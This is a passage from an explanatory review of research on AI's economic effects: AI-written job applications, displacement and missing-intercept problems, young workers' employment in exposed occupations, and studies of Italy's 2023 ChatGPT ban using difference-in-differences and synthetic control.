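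Their data also resemble the example of the ten applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, while the share of jobs filled fell to 97% of its earlier level. Each application was therefore less than half as likely to succeed. Freelancers spent about 1.1 minutes on each application, down from 1.5, but their combined time per job rose from 43 minutes to roughly 68. AI may not be the only reason, since the share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site also rose.

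The simulation is harder to reconcile with the satisfied employers in the résumé experiment. One possible explanation is that the software in that experiment improved a profile that people write once and use for every application. Correcting the profile's spelling doesn't hide whether someone has read a particular job post.

### Whom the tool helps most

AI does not necessarily make applications less informative. In a paper with the same title as the podcast episode, Cowgill and two co-authors argue that the effect depends on whether the tool helps strong or weak applicants more.

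Suppose employers score a strong applicant's letter at 8 and a weak applicant's at 4. If AI adds 1 point to the strong letter and 4 to the weak one, the scores become 9 and 8, and small differences in luck or taste can hide which applicant is better. If it adds 3 points to the strong letter and 1 to the weak one, the scores become 11 and 5, and employers can tell the applicants apart more easily. Cowgill thinks AI art may work the second way, because trained artists know how to describe the picture they want.

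AI seems to improve weaker applicants' cover letters more than stronger applicants'. On Freelancer.com, the tool improved tailoring only about half as much for people whose earlier letters were one standard deviation more tailored than average. In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) ran two field experiments and also found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most.

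The improvement did not lead to more interview invitations, because it was mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. A trial that counted only invitations would therefore have found no effect. Yet Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that AI made letters less informative, which could, according to their model, lead to worse matches between workers and jobs.

Employers could respond by setting harder tasks. On the podcast, Fradkin suggests that a take-home data analysis leaves more room for experts to stand out, even if everyone uses AI. But this works only as long as experts can improve on what the AI produces on its own.

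### Displacement in a French trial

Researchers need applicants whose competitors got no help to measure what applicants lose when others get it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, included such applicants in a French trial of job counselling that began in 2007. The participants were under 30, had at least a two-year degree and had been out of steady work for months. Private agencies provided the counselling through personal advisers, who met jobseekers weekly and looked for suitable vacancies.

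The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible jobseekers, with one area at each level. They then randomly selected which jobseekers would get an offer.

According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy trials, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than other jobseekers in the same areas. But those other jobseekers were 2.1 points less likely to have one than jobseekers in areas without the programme. People offered counselling were therefore only 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job than if there had been no programme, and an ordinary trial would have overstated their gain about sixfold. After a year, the 2.5-point gap had disappeared.

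The estimate of displacement is uncertain. The 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. The loss should also have been larger in areas where more people received offers, but Crépon and colleagues could not detect this pattern, perhaps because they had too few participants. The study had no data on less educated jobseekers, who may have lost jobs to the graduates too.

In standard economic models, people who search harder don't displace others, because employers create more jobs when workers become easier to find. Crépon and colleagues use a model in which each extra worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before, so firms create too few jobs to absorb all the extra searching. This model predicts more displacement when jobs are scarce. According to J-PAL, the loss among people without an offer was 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. If AI-written applications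 work the same way, they should cause the most displacement during recessions, leaving aside any effect of AI on the number of jobs.

### Estimating market effects from prices

Researchers can't easily repeat the French design on Freelancer.com, where people from all over the world compete for the same jobs. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) proposes a method that needs only one market. The method assumes that people affect each other only through prices.

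Suppose freelancers each work 20 hours a week at $20 an hour, earning $400. A new AI tool lets its users offer 22 hours. A small trial finds that users earn $440, a gain of $40, because a few extra hours don't change the going rate. If everyone gets the tool, each freelancer offers 2 extra hours, and the rate has to fall until employers want them.

To estimate how far the rate would fall, the platform randomly adds small fees or discounts to what individual employers pay and freelancers receive. These average out to zero, so they barely change the going rate, but they let the platform measure how people respond to price. Suppose that for each $1 fall in the rate, freelancers offer half an hour less and employers want half an hour more per freelancer. Each $1 fall then removes one of the 2 surplus hours, so the rate falls by $2 to $18. Freelancers end up working 21 hours and earning $378.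 The tool raises a freelancer's earnings by $40 if no one else has it, but lowers them by $22 if everyone does.

Munro and colleagues tested their estimates on a simulated freelance market, but their assumption about prices may fail in a real one. After Freelancer.com introduced its letter-writing tool, wages barely changed, while the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by half. An estimate based only on prices would have missed that weakening.

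## Workplace trials and the jobs of young workers

Freelancers on Freelancer.com compete for jobs that employers have already posted. AI could also change how many jobs employers post, and beginners have the most to lose if it can do the work they usually get. US payroll records show that young people's employment has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, even though the least experienced staff in workplace studies often gain the most from an AI tool.

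### Who gains when staff get an AI tool

Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* compares four well-known studies. The first, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, covered more than 5,000 customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, the less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour. The most experienced became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined slightly. The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so the study compares agents who already had it with agents who were still waiting for it.

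In several studies, AI helped less skilled or less educated people most. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, it improved the work of the weaker half of consultants by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. Noy and Zhang found that ChatGPT improved professionals' writing by 0.45 standard deviations, with larger gains for people who had scored lower at first. In another study, AI closed about 75% of the gap between more and less educated adults on a business problem. METR's first trial fits this pattern, since AI slowed down programmers who knew their code extremely well.

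Lichtinger accepts these results but doubts that they show AI reducing inequality at work. Everyone in each study did the same task, but juniors and seniors in a real firm do different ones. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, which AI can also do, while a partner looks after clients.

### The job that nobody advertises

Suppose a support team has ten novices who each resolve 20 issues a day and ten veterans who each resolve 30, for a total of 500. An AI tool lets each novice resolve 26 and makes no difference to the veterans. A trial would correctly measure a 30% gain for novices. But if customers still raise 500 issues a day, the veterans handle 300 of them, and the company needs only about eight novices for the other 200. It can reach that number without dismissing anyone by not replacing the next two novices who leave.

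The trial can't detect those two lost jobs because it compares employees who have the tool with employees who don't, and the people who would have filled the vacancies are in neither group. The tool does help novices, and in this example that is why the company needs fewer of them. The number of jobs could instead rise if better support encouraged customers to raise 600 issues a day, because the company would then need about twelve novices.

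A trial also fixes the task. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) models AI as taking over some simple tasks completely, speeding juniors up on the rest, and letting them take on some work that seniors used to do. The first two changes reduce the number of juniors a firm needs, and the third increases it. Trials mostly measure the second change, the speedup. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that in job advertisements from firms that adopted AI, tasks AI can do became rarer in junior posts, but there was no measurable shift of senior tasks to juniors.

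### Young workers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company ADP to study hiring and employment. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. The researchers rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of their work a language model could do or speed up, and split them into five groups. Software development is among the most exposed occupations, and manual labour and cleaning are among the least.

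Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

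The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young people in the most exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay changed little, so someone following only existing staff would have noticed almost nothing. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, with no similar decline where they mostly use it for help with a task.

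National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey (95% confidence interval −5.5 to 1.1). The two sources match closely in professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most in education, health and public administration. A change in how the bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs at firms outside the ADP sample, which includes few very small firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Census Bureau paper by Tucker, in which government records show a similar pattern by age and industry. They present their own findings as descriptive facts,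 not as estimates of AI's effect.

### Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether employers use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger instead identify firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, they use LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and find 10,433 such firms among about 281,000.

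Junior employment followed parallel trends at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. Within six quarters, it then fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break in its trend. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firms also gives a decline of about 9%, so a shock that hit all of an adopter's staff equally can't explain it. Firms might still have chosen to rely on senior staff for some other reason when they adopted AI. As in the payroll data, the decline came mainly from slower hiring.

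The Danish evidence points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Difference-in-differences estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or hours. Even users who reported saving more than an hour a day earned no more as a result. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, which fits the finding that AI helps beginners.

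Early-career employment declined in several of these occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate how much of the decline adoption could explain:

1. The early-career share of employment was about 8%, and it fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024.
2. The confidence interval allows a drop of at most 0.33 points due to adoption at workplaces that encouraged chatbots.
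3. About 43% of workplaces encouraged them, so adoption explains at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 of the 0.6 points, or roughly a quarter.

The disagreement may come from different definitions of adoption. An employer that tells staff they may use ChatGPT has changed much less than one that hires a specialist to redesign its work around AI, and only 3.7% of the US firms met the stricter definition. Timing doesn't explain the disagreement, because the US decline had already reached 9% by mid-2024.

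### The missing intercept

All these studies compare one group of jobs with another, but AI may have affected the comparison group too. Suppose AI lowers employment by 6% in exposed jobs and raises it by 4% in unexposed ones, because workers move between them. If the two groups start out the same size, total employment falls by 1%, but comparing them gives an estimated effect of −10 percentage points.

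Economists call this the missing-intercept problem. Moll, in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, explains it with an equation that, for this example, becomes

change in a job's employment = β × (1 if the job is exposed) + γ × (share of all jobs exposed).

Here β is −10%, γ is 8%, and the share is one half. Exposed jobs change by −10 + 4 = −6%, and unexposed jobs by 4%. The difference between them is −10%, which is β, the slope. The γ term is the same for every job, so it becomes part of the intercept, along with everything else that affected all jobs that year. The effect on total employment is (β + γ) × ½ = −1%. Multiplying only the slope by the exposed share would give −5%, five times the actual effect.

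The comparison can also understate job losses. If people who lost exposed jobs spent less in shops and restaurants, exposed jobs might fall by 14% and unexposed ones by 4%. The comparison would still give −10%, but total employment would have fallen by 9%.

*The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) illustrates how much this can matter, using research on the effect of Chinese imports on US jobs. Scaling up a comparison between regions gave an estimated loss of about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs. Two later studies modelled the whole economy. One estimated a loss of 2.2 million jobs, and the other a gain of about 1.5 million.

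The 9% gap between US adopters and other firms is just as ambiguous. Adopters account for about 16% of the jobs in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data. If they have the same share of junior jobs, the gap is consistent with all of these outcomes:

| What other firms do | Junior jobs at adopters | Junior jobs at other firms | All junior jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire everyone the adopters no longer hire | −7.6% | +1.4% | 0% |
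| Carry on as before | −9% | 0% | −1.4% |
| Also hire fewer juniors, expecting AI to do the work | −14% | −5% | −6.4% |

Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their result doesn't carry over to the whole economy without further assumptions.

In the payroll data, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. Their employment fell by 11% in those groups and grew by 10% elsewhere, so total youth employment fell by only 1.9%. If all youth employment would have grown by 10% without AI, the loss is about 12% of the 2022 level. If it would have grown by only 5%, and AI pushed young people into less exposed jobs, the loss is about 7%. The exposed groups' 19% shortfall relative to the less exposed groups is the same in both cases. In the less exposed occupations, young people's employment did not grow noticeably faster than older workers',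 so there is no clear sign that many moved there, but some may have gone to firms outside the sample.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the missing intercept is small in Denmark. The 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of the country's working hours and pay, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. In their model, adopters affect other firms only if the adopters' own hiring or pay changes, and neither changed. This argument fails if employers who haven't adopted AI stop hiring because they expect to adopt it. Adopters and non-adopters would then both hire less, and comparing them would show no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard recognize that this would bias their estimates towards zero. The survey of non-users can't rule this out, because it reached only people who had jobs.

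### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that interest rates explain the fall in young people's employment better than AI does. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Many of these occupations are in industries such as finance and information, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

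Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. In their August 2026 data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for interest-rate sensitivity narrows the gap only to 17.8. But the adjustment uses pre-2020 data that mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at adopters reacts differently to interest-rate surprises.

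Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal would explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17, which took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, so the decline is not just a correction in software hiring.

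Timing is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August, and few employers could have reorganized their work around AI so quickly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for changes affecting each firm as a whole, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. These firm-level estimates were also sensitive to later changes in how the team processed the data.

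Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers cut hiring early because they expected AI to do the work soon. That would be an effect of AI even though AI had not yet replaced anyone. If employers expected too much of AI, the jobs could come back. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this explanation with their data.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9, the largest reduction from any factor that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjusted figures are closer to the truth. But AI is good at the written, formal work that degrees prepare people for, so adjusting for education may also remove part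 of AI's real effect.

A general hiring freeze can look like harm specific to young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire nobody into it for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Fortune (2026) reports a related argument from Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo, who blames a job market with little hiring or firing.

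Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations that don't require a degree, where people start work younger and hiring patterns in exposed and unexposed jobs are more alike. The ageing argument can also be tested, because people who were 22 when hiring slowed in 2022 and 2023 turn 26 in 2026 and 2027, so a temporary slump should soon stop affecting the figures for this age group. If the gap is still as wide at the end of 2027, employers must have kept hiring fewer young people for these jobs long after the rate rises ended.

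## Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT and other gaps in access

AI's effect on young workers is hard to separate from the effects of interest rates and over-hiring because employers adopted AI gradually while other economic conditions were also changing. A sudden loss of access is much easier to date. People in Italy lost ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, while the rest of Europe kept it, and they got it back on 28 April. Researchers have used those four weeks to study software developers, share prices, financial analysts and hotel reviews.

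### Why researchers call the ban a natural experiment

Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. According to Chiara (2025), the ban followed press reports that a bug on 20 March had shown users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, also saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train AI, and Italy became the first European country to block the chatbot (Law Society of Ireland, *Italian watchdog puts short-term block on ChatGPT*, 2023). The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking Italian IP addresses.

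On 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of conditions (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to more transparency and more rights for users (ANSA, *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, 2023), and the service returned.

A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's exposure, but not other people's, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Italy's ban seems to be one. A privacy regulator imposed the ban, so it was not a response to ChatGPT's economic effects or to lobbying by threatened professions. It also came without warning, after many Italians had started using ChatGPT.

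Because the ban applied to all of Italy at once, comparing Italy with another country can capture spillovers between Italians, which a trial on a few hundred people leaves out. But the ban was not randomly assigned, so most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which assumes that without the ban Italy would have changed in the same way as its neighbours.

### Three studies of software developers

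Programmers use the website GitHub to store code and work on it together. The site keeps a public, time-stamped record of much of what they do, so researchers could measure output day by day.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published within three weeks of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered.

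The 50% drop was only in releases (finished versions of a program that other people can download) by developers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day, 2.4% of these developers published a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included about 960 of them in Italy, so roughly 12 fewer people published a release each day. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 10% to about 90%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by developers who listed no organisation.

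The same two economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four workdays before the ban and four during it. They recorded whether each user produced anything on a given day and found no significant overall effect.

Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose from 23% to about 25%. A measure of how many of their proposed code changes were good enough for project owners to accept rose by almost half. Only the second increase remained clearly significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. Experienced users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or requests for changes), but this decrease was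 no longer significant after the same adjustment.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they could not recognize. They cite a study in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They also accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including eight before the ban and four after it, and matched Italians to similar users abroad. They counted new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code to a project.

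| Study | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 paper | Austria, France | Publishing a release, among developers listing an organisation | −50% for two business days |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper | Austria, France, Spain | Producing anything that day | No significant overall effect; +8% to +9% for less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Number of contributions per week | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for novices |

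### Why one ban gave such different answers

Bonabi and colleagues explain the disagreement by saying that four days may be too short to show how ChatGPT affects a software project. But they estimate a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days, so the studies disagree even about the same week.

The studies measured different things in that week. If a programmer saves ten changes on each of two days before the ban and six on each of three days during it, the number of productive days rises by half while the number of changes falls by a tenth. This difference in measures cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count actions instead of productive days.

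The studies also define beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count the newer half of accounts as less experienced, including some more than six years old, while Bonabi and colleagues count only the newest quarter as novices. Mixing novices with more experienced people should make a loss look smaller, but should not turn it into a gain.

Extra time on GitHub may explain part of the gain. In Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, less experienced Italians worked about 16% more hours on the site during the ban, as inferred from their activity. If they would otherwise have spent that time talking to ChatGPT, their output could have risen even if ChatGPT had not been making their code worse.

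Bonabi and colleagues' estimate also depends on which weeks before the ban are used for comparison. None of their weekly estimates for that period differs significantly from the last week before the ban, which they take as support for parallel trends. But on a simple average of those estimates, Italian output relative to the comparison group was about 5% lower in the last four weeks before the ban than in the previous four. Comparing the ban with only the later four weeks gives a fall of about 4% instead of 6.4%. However, Italian output recovered once ChatGPT returned, which is hard to explain if output was just continuing an earlier decline.

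They also report that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6%. This result is even harder to interpret because it comes from comparing the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban itself. The increase may reflect people catching up on reviews, or something unrelated to ChatGPT.

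Large samples do little to settle these disagreements. All the Italians in a study share the same weather, holidays and news, so an unusual week in Italy affects them all. Adding 50,000 Italian developers would reduce the error from differences between people, but the study would still have only one country with a ban.

### Share prices, analysts and hotel reviews

Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. They classed companies in the information sector and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to AI. They left out finance, which is also highly exposed, partly because European banks were in trouble that spring.

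During the ban, exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse than expected. This estimate combines two gaps. In Italy, exposed companies did about 4% worse than other companies, while elsewhere in Europe, exposed companies did 4.7% better than others. If the exposed Italian companies would have had the same gain without the ban, more than half of the estimated loss is a gain they missed.

The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that some large companies may have benefited because the ban held back smaller rivals. Like the comparisons between exposed and unexposed jobs, the 9% figure measures how much some companies lost relative to others, not the effect on the country as a whole.

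Four weeks without ChatGPT can't plausibly explain a 9% fall in these companies' value. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its yearly profit, earning nothing for four weeks would reduce their value by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared stricter regulation for years to come, which Bertomeu and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why the shares didn't recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned.

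Their study of financial analysts comes closer to testing AI use. It covered 177 analysts who followed 112 Italian companies, and identified those working in Italy by the country codes of their office phone numbers. During the ban, analysts in Italy were about 11% less likely to publish a forecast than foreign analysts covering the same company. Bad news about a company should affect both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap.

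Competition between analysts could still distort the result. If analysts in Italy published ten fewer forecasts and foreign analysts published five more to fill the gap, the measured difference between the two groups would be 15 forecasts, but investors would have only five fewer to read.

The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds evidence from software that detects AI-written text. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened. That gap costs anyone who trades the shares money, including people who have never used ChatGPT, so it is one of the few outcomes in these studies that includes an effect on non-users.

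*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of hotels in Italy with reviews of hotels in Germany and France. It found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices. More reviews could help travellers or mislead them, depending on whether the writers had stayed at the hotels. The estimate may be too small, since a German tourist reviewing a hotel in Rome from home could still use ChatGPT during the ban.

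### How synthetic control works

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) routes internet traffic through another country, so an Italian user can appear to be in France. Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily Google searches in 25 EU countries to measure interest in VPNs, applying a form of synthetic control.

Difference-in-differences often treats all comparison countries alike. Synthetic control gives more weight to the countries that, in combination, behaved most like the affected one. The standard version has five steps:

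1. Choose an outcome, and a pool of countries that the event did not affect.
2. Find weights for those countries, none of them negative and adding up to 1, so that their weighted average follows Italy's figures before the ban as closely as possible.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same average during the ban. This "synthetic Italy" estimates what would have happened without it.
4. Subtract synthetic Italy from the real one.
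5. Repeat the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had been the one with the ban. If many of them show gaps as large as Italy's, the result could easily be chance.

Suppose there are only two comparison countries, and a search index takes these made-up values:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | First working day of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 40 | 44 | 42 | 96 |
| Country A | 30 | 36 | 32 | 34 |
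| Country B | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 |
| Synthetic Italy (half A, half B) | 40 | 44 | 42 | 44 |

An equal mix of the two countries matches Italy on all three days, though neither country resembles it alone. Searches in this synthetic Italy reach 44 on the first working day of the ban, so the estimated effect is 96 − 44 = 52.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a generalized version of the method. It estimates a few patterns shared by all the countries, such as a Europe-wide rise in interest in VPNs, and how strongly each country follows each pattern. It then uses the patterns to predict what Italy's figures would have been without the ban.

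The search index was 52 points higher than predicted on the first working day of the ban, and about 21 points higher on average over that week. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, barely changed overall. But use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

The method's reliability depends on how well the mix of comparison countries matches Italy. A mix that tracks Italy for three weeks may do so by luck, and its weights may not suit the fourth week. Step 5 can also provide only limited evidence. With 24 comparison countries, Italy would have a 1 in 25 chance of showing the largest gap even if the ban had no effect.

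### How evasion shrinks the estimate

The search data show that more people wanted a way around the block, but not how many found one. This matters because a study of all Italian developers averages over people who lost ChatGPT, people who evaded the block and people who had never used it. If evading the block costs nothing,

measured effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of users who stayed blocked × effect of losing it.

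Suppose 40% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and half of them evaded the ban. Then only 20% lost access, and a 6.4% fall in total output implies a 32% fall for each developer who lost it. If 80% used it and nobody evaded the ban, the implied fall is 8%. Researchers who know neither share can't tell these cases apart.

Evading the ban can also reduce output by itself, because it takes time. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) think this probably explains the brief fall in releases. If they are right, the fall over those two days reflected the time people spent finding a VPN more than the value of ChatGPT.

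Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large role for VPNs by analysing only the first week of the ban, when they assumed few people had a VPN, and got similar results. But searches for VPNs jumped that week, which makes the check less convincing.

ChatGPT users could also have switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Italy or the comparison countries. Bertomeu and colleagues support the latter account for Bard, dating its European launch to July 2023. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available, but few developers seem to have switched to it because of the ban, since Bonabi and colleagues found similar falls in output for programming languages it fully supported and for other languages.

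A harm such as loneliness would be even harder to detect. Suppose giving up ChatGPT makes its users 0.10 standard deviations less lonely, as the two-week withdrawal trial estimated. If 10% of Italian adults used it and half of them evaded the ban, average loneliness would fall by 0.005 standard deviations. Researchers would have to survey about 630,000 people in Italy and as many elsewhere to detect that drop reliably, even if nothing else changed in either place.

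### What a ban in April 2023 leaves out

ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, so its Italian users were early adopters, and none had used it for long. The models were also much weaker than today's. A programmer in 2023 could ask for a piece of code and paste it in, but could not leave an AI agent to work on a project for a day.

The ban's short length also limits what we can learn about institutions. Bertomeu and colleagues note that people widely expected ChatGPT to return, though nobody knew when. If a tool is expected back within weeks, an employer has little reason to hire someone to replace it, and newspapers and schools have little reason to rebuild newsrooms or rewrite exams. The ban therefore produced few of the general-equilibrium effects that a permanent ban would, even though it covered a whole country.

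Harm from years of AI use may also persist through a month without it, an effect called hysteresis. A ban could even make that harm look like a benefit of AI, because people who have forgotten how to work without AI perform worst when they lose access. The fall in novices' output might partly reflect such dependence, though ChatGPT had been out for only four months, which left little time for skills to fade.

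Another ban on a single assistant would be less informative now. The Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in January 2025, according to Chiara's report. Italians could still use ChatGPT, so a study of that block would mostly measure the effect of switching chatbots.

### Service outages

Outages interrupt access to AI far more often than government bans do. OpenAI, for example, paused ChatGPT in March 2023 after discovering the bug that led to the Italian ban. Users rarely expect an outage, so researchers can compare what happens during one with what happens during the same hours on other days.

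A worldwide outage leaves no unaffected country to compare with. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users, but that misses any effect the two groups share. They also have to check that demand did not cause the outage. If a service fails because millions of students are using it before an exam, stress will be unusually high during the outage because of the exam.

Most people can postpone a task until a short outage ends. If a programmer writes 20 fewer lines during an outage and 20 more that evening, a study of the outage alone will find a loss that the programmer made up the same day. Research on harm has the same problem. More calls to a crisis line during an outage could show that some people normally turn to a chatbot instead, but not whether years of chatbot use had made crises more or less common.

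### Stack Overflow and countries without ChatGPT

In some countries the gap in access lasted much longer. Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 paper lists China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was unavailable. These countries differ from Italy or the United States in so many ways that researchers could learn little about AI by comparing national mental health or employment. Researchers have had more success with a narrower comparison between websites.

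Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, with activity on Russian and Chinese forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. They concluded, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, that widespread use of ChatGPT had reduced the use of such forums. Bonabi and colleagues describe a study that found fewer questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. This suggests that people were not simply losing interest in online forums.

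A programmer who asks ChatGPT privately may get a good answer, but nobody else can read it, so someone who never uses AI finds fewer public answers to new problems. A trial on individuals would miss this possible harm because both groups would search the same shrinking site. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that AI developers may lose too, because they train models on what people write there.

Comparing forums captures this shared loss, but only if activity on the foreign forums changed as Stack Overflow's would have without ChatGPT. Suppose Stack Overflow's activity falls from 100 to 75 while a Russian forum's falls from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is a fall of 20 points. If the Russian forum lost those 5 points because its users reached ChatGPT through VPNs, or because the war in Ukraine disrupted Russia's technology industry, the true effect is a fall of 25. A slump in programming jobs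 across Europe or in the United States could instead have reduced activity on Stack Overflow alone, making the estimate too large.

Chinese forums no longer show what happens without AI, because Chinese programmers now have capable assistants of their own, including DeepSeek. Even the original comparison measured forum activity, not how many people failed to find an answer they needed.

### Free access for students and whole countries

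Governments and universities can also create a gap by giving some people better access. Estonia, for example, launched a national programme in 2025 to give upper-secondary students AI assistants. An offer to a whole year group reaches friends and classmates together, so researchers can detect spillovers within a school that they would miss in a trial on individual students.

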